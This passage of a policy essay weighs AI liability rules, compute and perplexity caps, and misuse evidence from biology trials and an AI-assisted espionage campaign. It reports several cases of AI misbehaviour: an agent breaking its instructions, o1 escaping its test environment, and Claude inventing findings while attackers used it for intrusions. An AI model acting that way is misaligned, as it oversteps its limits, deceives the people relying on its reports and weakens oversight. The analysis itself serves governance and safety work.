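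Victims also find strict liability easier to use because they don't have to prove carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still forming. A country that wants strict liability will probably have to legislate for it.

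The usual objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is good when developers also collect most of the benefits, but weaker for, say, a medical tool that costs a doctor $20 a month. Its maker would pay for every death it contributed to and earn almost nothing from the lives it saved. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI mostly fits existing accident law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and with those that benefit third parties, and he favours targeted changes over a new body of law.

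Strict liability for a tool's maker has another drawback. If the maker pays whenever the tool's advice turns out badly, an accountant using the tool has less reason to check that advice by phoning the supplier. Courts can reduce this problem by lowering the damages awarded to careless victims, but then they still have to judge carelessness.

### Aguirre's rule

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes strict liability for companies, but not end users, that create or host advanced systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. If a court blames a model developer for 60% of a $10 million loss and a bankrupt product builder for the other 40%, the developer pays all $10 million. Aguirre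 wants this because AI systems have long supply chains and nobody fully understands how they work, so a victim could spend years trying to establish who was at fault.

He would add personal liability for executives, in some cases criminal, because he expects ordinary lawsuits to end in fines too small to matter much to large companies. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. He cites the strict liability that the law already imposes for transporting explosives, petrol and infectious agents as a precedent.

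A company could avoid the stricter rule through a safe harbor, an exemption it would earn by making a safety case. The case would have to show that the system is weak, narrow, passive or built with little computing power, or that it comes with good enough guarantees of safety, security and control. Ordinary fault-based liability would then apply. A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability would qualify as weak, and a powerful question-answering system that can barely act alone would qualify as passive. Self-driving cars would keep their existing regulation without extra liability. Systems that lack two of the three properties would qualify more easily. Once regulators have written safety rules, companies would qualify for the exemption by following them instead.

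The proposal's main attraction is speed. Companies are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could clarify the rule for the riskiest systems without first agreeing on detailed technical standards. Aguirre hopes that companies facing this liability won't build systems with all three properties until they can control them.

### What an approval button would buy

Whether the rule would lead companies to build tools depends on what counts as passive. If a system counts as passive whenever a person approves its actions, the cheapest response is to add an approval button. A company that expects $50 million a year in claims under strict liability, and would lose $1 million in sales by asking users to click "approve", will add the button whether or not anyone reads the requests. The evidence on Claude Code suggests that many people won't read them carefully. The company can also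 argue that the user is to blame for approving the mistake.

Aguirre's wording is stricter than this. A passive system has to be "largely incapable of independent action", and the company has to prove it. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly every leading model, because a few lines of scaffolding can turn a chatbot into an agent. A company whose model couldn't qualify would gain nothing by selling it as a tool.

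The safe harbor would work better if it applied to a finished product. The software would have to prevent the system from acting without approval, and the company would have to show, by planting dangerous requests, that its customers' reviewers catch most of them. The company would lose the exemption if it widened the product's permissions. Model developers could keep their own exemption by imposing the same conditions on companies that build on their models. Meeting these conditions would cost too much for products that sort email, and companies would instead accept strict liability for losses that are mostly small. The cost would be worthwhile for a few decisions where mistakes are expensive, and the rule could lead companies to build real tools for those.

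### When the dangerous system is a tool

The safe harbor for passive systems creates a bigger problem if transformative AI comes first as a tool, because the most powerful system in the world would fall under the lighter rule.

A tool might have a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of helping a criminal cause $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. Under Hand's formula, the developer should adopt safeguards that halve the risk for $3 million, because they reduce the expected loss by $5 million. The developer would not have to pay for the remaining $5 million a year in expected losses. Negligence law would achieve less than this example suggests, because a court would have to reconstruct these numbers after the disaster and might decide that the criminal's choice, not the developer's carelessness, caused the harm.

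Aguirre addresses misuse elsewhere in his plan. He thinks an expert virology system should probably be regulated more closely even if it is narrow and passive. But he offers liability as the quick measure because regulation takes years, and during those years a dangerous tool would be subject only to ordinary negligence law.

His own institute, the Future of Life Institute, has since proposed a model bill for American states that would close much of this gap. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, published in July 2026, has no test for autonomy. It covers general models trained with more than a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, whether they produce predictions, recommendations or actions. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Those who release open-weight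 models would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving models that others derived from theirs. Contracts that shift this liability to customers would be void.

The bill still leaves some gaps. It exempts models designed and deployed for a single task, which could include a specialised virology tool. For models that developers don't release openly, it doesn't specify whether a criminal's decision breaks the causal link between the model and the harm.

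It also exempts deployers, though they remain liable under other laws. This makes sense when someone misuses a tool, since the user is a criminal who can't pay and the deployer may have done nothing unusual. It makes less sense for an agent whose deployer gave it access to a power station. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would instead hold whoever runs the model liable. That gives deployers a strong reason to limit permissions, but it covers only an AI's actions, not bad advice. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, on product liability, is a compromise under which developers, distributors and deployers could all be jointly liable, with each one's final share based on its contribution to the harm.

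### The law in December 2026

No major jurisdiction has adopted Aguirre's rule. Some American authorities have rejected the excuse that an agent acted by itself. California has barred it since 1 January 2026 under AB 316, which Srinivasan (2026) describes as covering anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Britain goes further for self-driving cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy, according to interface, a think tank. This follows the principle of holding liable whoever can prevent the harm, because a passenger who isn't driving can do little to prevent it.

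Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa reports that Ferguson argued that when companies claimed a system had slipped out of human control, the records later showed it had done what someone told it to do. The PocketOS agent is a counterexample because it broke its instructions, but Ferguson's point about responsibility doesn't depend on every agent obeying. The FTC has also begun an industry-wide investigation of leading AI developers, as the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported in October.

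Ferguson is much more lenient about misuse. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He thought a company whose product has lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. His position is therefore fairly strict on agents and lenient on tools, but it is one official's view, with no new rule or court decision behind it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, adds that consumer-protection law covers what agents do but criminal hacking laws may not, because they usually require intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

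The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for countries to implement it. The directive is weaker than the strict liability Aguirre wants, because the victim still has to show a defect. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses, so the building company couldn't use it to recover its $200,000. Developers of tools may also face less liability under it than developers of agents. The directive's recitals say that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that bad advice isn't covered, but that argument would be much harder to make about software that administered the wrong dose to a patient.

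Congress has several proposals but has passed none. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This would cover an agent that breaks into someone else's computer. It would do little about a tool that gives a criminal exactly what he asked for, because the criminal takes the harmful action and intends it. Most of the bill would also take 18 months to come into effect, and agents may have changed a great deal by then. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act similarly aims to make it easier for outsiders to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

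Other proposals would cover tools. The AI LEAD Act applies to software that makes decisions or assists in them, and would allow strict liability claims against developers. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and able to pay (National Law Review 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). Some senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users who misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Another Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could leave victims worse off in states with stronger rules.

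### Insurance, and losses too large to pay

Insurance can make liability effective for ordinary mistakes. An insurer that covers 10,000 payment agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000, can expect about 100 claims and $20 million in losses a year. It can charge each customer a little over $2,000 and offer a discount to those who cap payments or hold suspicious ones. The premium then gives small deployers a price for a risk they could not have estimated themselves.

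The calculation fails if the agents all make the same mistake at once. If one update to a shared model misdirects every payment in the same week, the insurer owes $2 billion, a hundred times what it expected to pay in a year. This is a realistic worry because nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from three companies. Tools can spread a shared error too, but the different professionals using them will catch some of it at different times, and many are already insured against their own bad decisions.

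Insurers also need to know what can go wrong and who caused it. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior doubts that anyone can foresee AI's harms well enough for accident law to work normally. She also notes that evidence linking a decision to the final harm is often missing. Logs would help supply that evidence. Foreseeing harms is harder, though a year of records on mistaken payments gives an insurer a much better basis for setting a price than it would have for a new kind of catastrophe.

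The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the largest harms, because no company could pay for them. If a company worth $20 billion runs a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $2 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $2 billion a year. The company can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year, and it has a financial reason to deal with only 1% of the risk. This is true whether the system is a tool that helps someone start a pandemic or an agent that shuts down a power grid.

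A government could require companies to share such losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance, and all of them contribute if one has a major accident. Sharing losses this way would give AI companies a strong reason to watch each other. But the act also caps the industry's total liability, and a similar cap for AI would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

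Courts could also make companies pay extra for incidents that nearly became disasters. The Institute for Law & AI commentary recommends that developers face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If the $20 billion company had one such incident a year, each would have to cost it about $2 billion beyond the actual damage to reflect the full risk. Courts would struggle to justify that figure, though even a tenth of it would get a board's attention. This approach should work better for agents than for tools, because an escaped agent usually leaves records and angry victims, while a failed attempt to build a weapon with a tool may never be discovered.

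Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that developers may avoid investigating or disclosing risks that could later be used against them in court, even though society depends on them to find those risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. Aguirre also accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. Both are right about catastrophes, since compensation means little if the people who would sue are dead, but compensation afterwards is enough for a mistaken payment.

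### Which rules to adopt

- Negligence should remain the basic rule for both tools and agents. It works best for tools that professionals can check. Published standards of care and mandatory logs would make it more useful for agents.
- Legislatures should bar the excuse that the AI acted by itself. The ban adds little for tools and prevents a good deal of evasion with agents.
- Strict liability for everyday harm is worth having for agents, with product builders and deployers jointly liable and developers included when the model broke its limits. It can backfire with tools by weakening the reason for professionals to check the advice, so it is a reversing measure.
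- Aguirre's safe harbor for passive systems also reverses. It helps if agents are the main danger and companies have to prove that people really decide. It does harm if the first transformative system is a tool, because the tool would face the weaker rule.
- Strict developer liability for catastrophes is robust, provided it covers advice as well as actions and includes dangerous specialised models.
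- The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is useful for agents but needs a companion rule for misuse.
- Governments should require insurance for agents that handle other people's money or property. For catastrophes they should create a shared pool, but rely mainly on checks before release, because neither insurance nor a pool could cover the worst losses.

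## Controls on computing power

A government can check a model before release only if it knows the model exists and can hold it back. Tracking chips helps with both, because leading AI companies need huge numbers of specialised chips, and a government can count and restrict these far more easily than software, which anyone can copy in minutes.

These controls apply to training compute, the total computation used to make a model, and inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. They often give inference compute as a rate, in FLOP per second. Training compute has a large effect on what a model can do, while inference compute limits how many copies can work at once, how fast they work and how long each can spend on a problem.

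### Why governments can control chips

Very few companies make AI chips. According to *Keep the Future Human*, one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. A regulator could find out where most new chips go by asking a few sellers.

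The largest sites are also hard to hide. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle as the largest it knew of, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of comparison). The site had cost about $35 billion and could draw about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Chips can also help enforce rules. Many phones already have hardware that lets only approved software run. AI chips could use similar features to report how much computing they do, block connections to unlisted chips, or stop when a licence runs out. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. If it answers a signed message within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre thinks existing chips could support a first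 version of these controls, though a robust system would need changes to later generations.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Chips do seem to be such a bottleneck for a company that wants to train a leading model or run millions of copies of it, but they are no obstacle to someone who downloads a finished model and needs only one copy.

### Four controls, and how many agents a limit allows

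Governments can use this bottleneck in four ways:

- Reporting thresholds require companies to tell a regulator when they use more than a set amount of computation.
- Training caps forbid anyone to make a model with more than a set amount.
- Inference limits restrict how much computing power a system can use while it runs.
- Export rules restrict which countries and companies can buy or rent the chips.

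Thresholds and caps on training compute work in much the same way for tools and agents, because they affect which capabilities exist, and developers can add the scaffolding that makes a model an agent after training. Limits on inference matter much more for agents than for tools, as a rough calculation shows.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model does about two operations for each of its active parameters, the stored numbers that take part in the calculation. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and the law allows 10²⁰ FLOP per second:

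```
one token          = 2 × 100 billion     = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP
one running stream = 50 × 2 × 10¹¹       = 10¹³ FLOP per second
streams allowed    = 10²⁰ / 10¹³         = 10 million
```

This assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic all the time and ignores the extra work of handling long documents. At 20% efficiency, the limit would allow 2 million streams. But an agent waiting for a test to finish uses almost no computation, so the same chips could support more agents than streams.

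Even 2 million streams would be about 2,000 times the number of agents in Anthropic's enzyme search, and each would write several times faster than anyone can read. If the danger comes from agents, reducing the limit a hundredfold would remove 99% of the streams that could act at once.

With tools, the same reduction would mostly make people wait longer for answers. A person has to read each answer and decide what to do, so human attention is often a tighter limit than computing power. The reduction would also do very little to prevent misuse. A dangerous answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in about two seconds at full efficiency.

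Some tools need a lot of inference compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most planned laws assumed AI would improve through ever larger initial training, while companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. A tight limit on inference compute could therefore make a tool less capable, but a limit of 10²⁰ wouldn't do so for most questions. A mathematics model making 1,000 attempts at a proof in parallel would use a ten-thousandth of that limit.

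The number of agents that the world's chips can run is also growing faster than the chips' total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the number that could be run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. One year is a short record, but if the trend continues, a limit in FLOP per second would have to fall over time just to hold the number of agents steady.

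### Aguirre's figures

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits on both training and running:

| | Total computation | Computing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| The law forbids anything above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

About 1,000 H100 chips together perform 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second. The United States would begin by asking companies to pause any training run above the cap, and within about a year would require them to register large runs. It would also negotiate a treaty with China and any other country able to make advanced chips. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance, and could lower the caps as methods improved or raise them if safety research justified it.

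A company might try to avoid a cap by dividing a system into parts, so Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a given output. The total includes training, preparing the data, and running any other model that contributed. If a company trains a large model and uses its answers to train a small one, the small model's total includes the large model's total.

The rate is the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the last one. By that definition, ten million agents passing work to each other should add up to one system, but ten million unrelated chats shouldn't. Aguirre also suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as a shortcut. This shortcut would treat the two cases alike, so a regulator would need to know which chips were working together.

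Aguirre stops tracing computation back at any point where a person made a significant change to the input, which makes the cap much stricter for agents. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a group of agents then runs at the maximum rate, each building on the others' work. They would reach the total cap in about 104 days:

```
(10²⁷ − 10²⁶) / 10²⁰ = 9 million seconds ≈ 104 days
```

Scientists who substantially reworked the results every week would never get close to the limit, because each revision would restart the running total. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but also a reason to call trivial edits "significant", much as the exemption for passive systems could reward companies for adding an approval button that nobody uses carefully.

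The caps are rather poorly suited to the models of 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the cap. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a company would pass the cap about five months after a run of that size. Companies don't always publish their totals, so one may already have passed the cap.

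But a model can be a capable agent while using far less compute than the cap allows. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the disclosure covers "most" Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

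This also creates a gap in Aguirre's liability plan, which would exempt systems from strict liability if they stayed below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. If the threshold were 10²⁶, some of the most capable agents on sale might fall below it. His stricter accounting could raise their totals, particularly if other models wrote some of their training data, but the threshold clearly needs to be lower.

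### What current laws count

Existing laws use thresholds like Aguirre's to decide which models need extra attention. They don't forbid larger ones:

| Rule | Training threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk", which the provider must assess and manage |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
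| 2023 US executive order (since rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report to the government |
| Future of Life Institute's model liability bill (a proposal) | 10²⁶ FLOP, provisionally | The developer is strictly liable for catastrophes |

All four thresholds count the computing power used to train a system but not to run it. A developer could therefore go from running a thousand agents to running a million without crossing any of them.

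The tenfold difference between Europe's and California's computing thresholds matters more now that strong models need less training. By Anthropic's figures, several leading Claude models could fall below California's threshold but above Europe's. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

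Even a well-chosen compute threshold only determines who has duties. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover that year's OpenAI hack. If lawmakers expect agents, they need to write duties that cover what agents do inside a company and on other people's computers, as well as the release of a model.

### Who can buy or rent the chips

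American export rules have changed direction several times. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, announced that it would withdraw a broad rule on AI chips that was just about to take effect (*BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*). In January 2026, the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on sales to China, so that officials would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of normally refusing them.

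Under the relaxed policy, described in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total computing power of the exported chips can't exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. Exporters must also describe how the buyer will keep military and other prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, and list any customers in China and several other countries who will rent them remotely.

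On 31 May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China also need licences for advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). Renting chips is harder to control than buying them, because a laboratory can use chips in someone else's data centre without importing any.

Restricting remote access to chips is useful for both tools and agents because a company can rent chips to train a model or to run one. With agents, the restrictions also limit how much work a rival can automate, and this effect grows as agents take over more tasks. With tools, fewer chips mean slower training and fewer users, but a single copy of a model can still give a government's weapons designers the answers they need. Export rules also have no effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was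 six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

### Limiting models by how well they predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring the model instead of the chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

```
loss       = average of −ln(p) over all tokens
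perplexity = e^loss
```

A language model's loss and perplexity are both lower when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposed limits, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to today's practice of having monitors read a model's written reasoning.

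Measuring perplexity has an advantage over counting FLOP. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips, the compute total falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to raw compute for this reason.

Comparing companies' models by loss per token would take some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 70 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.54, though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would mostly fix this.

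Cheating on a limit on pre-training perplexity is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never wrote the letter Z could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the data but points out that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored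 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also expects companies facing a limit on pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that Anthropic also worries companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

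More reinforcement learning can produce tools as well as agents, such as a model that reasons for longer about a mathematician's problem. But it rewards models for getting things done, and companies most want to sell agents. The o1 model broke out of its test environment even though it had trained on puzzles rather than hacking. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore probably tilt development towards agents, though nobody has measured by how much.

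A cap on computing power would still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once companies had no other way to improve. Larsen and colleagues think further training of existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still support the cap as a first standard that companies could strengthen.

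Compute caps and perplexity limits each cover some of what the other misses. Aguirre's compute total includes reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture, while perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining that a compute total doesn't. Neither measure captures better methods of reinforcement learning. Detecting those requires testing the finished model, and Kaplan suggests tracking its overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

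### Better methods, cheaper chips and who holds the keys

The most serious problem for compute caps is that a fixed amount of computation produces more capability every year. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for leading models fell at the same rate, one that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 6 × 10²⁵ in three years. Aguirre accepts that a cap might then have to be lowered, or might stop being useful.

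backslashN worries that this has almost happened, because treaties that monitor large clusters won't work if small ones can train dangerous models. The arithmetic is less alarming for now. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes at least 3,200 H100s at full efficiency, which is above Aguirre's reporting line of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. But if methods became ten times as efficient, about 320 chips would be enough, and the line would miss them.

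Small groups may not get the full benefit of better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. This could keep a cap on training compute effective for longer, although runs just under the cap would be large enough to benefit too.

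Cheaper hardware also makes monitoring harder because a regulator would have many more owners to watch. Aguirre priced 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at about $5 million in the newest chips, and cites a trend of about a 30% annual fall in the cost of the same performance. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $840,000 after five years. Ownership is already fairly varied, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories.

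Caps can also shift effort instead of reducing it. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused methods would pile up during a pause, and that a company that broke the limit could catch up quickly. A cap on training alone would free chips to run existing models, so it could increase the number of agents at work. Something like this happened when OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August and other models took up most of the computing power.

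Whoever can switch off the world's AI chips has a great deal of power. Aguirre suggests that chips could require signatures from several independent authorities, who could see how much computing a company does without seeing its data or models. He concedes that this would look much like nationalising computation. These safeguards make abuse harder, but they would have to withstand governments with strong reasons to weaken them. A licensing system could also still favour the companies that already own the most chips.

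### Which controls are worth having

Reporting thresholds for computing power are useful whether the next powerful system is a tool or an agent, because governments need the information in either case and the thresholds impose little burden. They should cover the rate of computing as well as the total used in training, include what companies run internally, and fall as methods improve.

Caps on training compute also make sense whether the first transformative systems are tools or agents, because they hold back dangerous capabilities in both. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is too high to restrain agents like those already being sold, and any cap needs regular revision and an agreement that includes China. Inference should also be limited, or companies will run more agents.

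Limits on inference compute are much more useful for governing agents than tools. With tools, they mainly cause delays, and they can't stop one person from getting one dangerous answer. Governments should develop ways to measure inference use now and apply the first limits to large groups of connected agents, particularly those doing AI research, without restricting ordinary question-answering.

Export rules are somewhat useful whether the first transformative systems are tools or agents. They are more useful with agents, because the computing power a rival has to run agents determines how much work it can automate. The rules delay rivals rather than provide permanent safety, and they do nothing about models that are already public.

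A perplexity limit is useful if progress comes mainly from pretraining. Used alone, it could backfire by pushing companies towards training that produces agents. It should take effect only alongside limits based on tests of the finished model.

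## Misuse and the concentration of power

Limits on computing power can delay a dangerous model, but once somebody has built a tool that reliably does what its user wants, the danger depends largely on who uses it. If transformative AI comes first as a tool, the main danger is therefore misuse, whether by criminals who buy access, thieves who copy the model, or the governments and companies that own it.

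Someone who gets a plan for a crime from an AI tool still has to find the materials, do the skilled parts and perhaps recruit accomplices, who can bungle the job or call the police. How much the tool helps depends on whether the person lacked knowledge or something else. Researchers have tested this most carefully in biology.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. The rest could use only the internet.

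Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

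Those models had looked much stronger in written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than an internet-only group, and sometimes better than experts, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group.

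The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts from the trial and add that the AI often gave bad advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The review found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice. But models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

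Experts may also be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for security at all.

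Agents could weaken the practical barrier by controlling laboratory equipment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that combine biology and programming, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In a physical test, a robot running code written by one of OpenAI's smaller models assembled DNA correctly. This is a small part of making a weapon, but it used to require a trained person.

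### An accomplice that doesn't need recruiting

The clearest evidence of what agents add to misuse comes from computer crime, where an agent can do the whole job because none of it is physical. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

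Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At the midpoints of those ranges, one person could supervise about 25 such jobs at once. In practice the number would have been lower, because Claude exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so the attackers had to check its work.

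These attackers kept a human in the loop, but this protected nobody because the human was one of the attackers. A law that requires human approval for high-stakes actions can prevent accidents, but it won't stop criminals who can approve the actions themselves.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that lone individuals and small criminal groups were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only the use of its own models, so the report can't show how common such attacks are.

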